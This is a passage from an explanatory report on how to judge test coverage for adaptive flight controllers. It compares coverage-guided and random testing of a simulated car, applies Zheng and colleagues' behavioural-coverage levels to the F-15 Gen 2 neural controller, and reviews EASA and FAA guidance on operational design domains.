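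They argue that this could find gaps that other measures miss. If nobody wrote a requirement for overtaking an unusually wide vehicle, the program may contain no code for it, and neither code coverage nor requirements coverage would prompt a tester to try it. In the F/A-18 flights, flying in the wake of another aircraft led one adaptive controller into a severe roll oscillation, so "close behind another aircraft" would have been a useful entry in a list of situations.

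Hawkins and Alexander tested the idea on a simulated car that had to find a target on a small road network. They divided three distances into six levels each, which gave 216 classes of situation. One test generator made random maps and ran only those that filled an empty class, while the other ran every random map. Both had the same computing time, and the team repeated the comparison five times.

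| Average result | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Classes covered | about 170 (80%) | about 78 (36%) |
| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

The guided method covered more than twice as many classes but found no more faults. In another experiment, differences in coverage accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in the number of runs that found faults.

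The team planted 20 faults but used only the seven that were easiest to trigger. This made the test easy for random maps and limits what can be concluded about harder faults. Even without a planted fault, the car had an accident in about a third of runs, so some apparent discoveries were probably coincidences. The guided method had a clearer advantage, 16 percentage points, on two faults that appeared only during overtaking. Hawkins and Alexander expect larger benefits for mature software with subtler faults, but their experiment did not test this.

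The choice of classes matters as much as the number covered. All three distances described the target's surroundings or the length of the journey, but not how the other cars behaved. A flight tester could likewise cover hundreds of classes of speed and altitude and learn little about a fault that depends on the pilot's timing.

### Behavioural coverage

Zheng and colleagues propose judging tests by how much of the whole system's behaviour they exercise, and describe three levels. The F-15 examples here apply that idea to an aircraft their paper does not discuss.

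| Level | What the tests should include | Possible F-15 example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Meaningful objects, relations and changes of state | Joining formation while a stabilator locks |
| Safety | Known hazards and dangerous combinations | A pilot-induced oscillation near a load limit |
| Assurance boundary | Conditions close to the limits of what engineers have assumed or verified | Errors just inside and outside a dead zone, or commands at the edge of the floating limiter |

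The boundary level is the most useful addition for a controller like Gen 2, whose dead zone blocked the roll errors that the network needed to learn from. Requiring damaged-aircraft runs with errors on both sides of the dead zone's threshold would have drawn testers' attention to that setting, though the runs might not have reproduced the oscillation.

Zheng and colleagues would also record the circumstances of each failure, including the events leading up to it, and group similar failures together. Engineers could use these groups to decide when a monitor should switch from the learning controller to a simpler, verified one. The F-15's monitors already made such a switch.

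The proposal gives no formula for a coverage score and no experiment showing that test suites with higher scores find more faults. The results from the simulated car are a reason to ask for that experiment before using behavioural coverage to judge whether testing was enough.

### Guidance on operating conditions

The guidance aviation authorities had published by 2024 dealt mainly with models that finish learning before they enter service. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model has to work. They must then show that their data represent that domain adequately. The joint draft standard from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, which Cofer described in 2023, also deals with already trained models.

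This approach would suit the pre-trained F-15 network. Its domain would include speed, altitude, airflow angles and surface positions. To cover damage, the domain would also have to include the canard positions missing from the network's original data.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use. Gen 2 keeps learning in use. The aircraft's response to the next stick movement depends partly on 23 weights, which developers could leave out even if they listed every speed, altitude and lock angle in Gen 2's operating domain.
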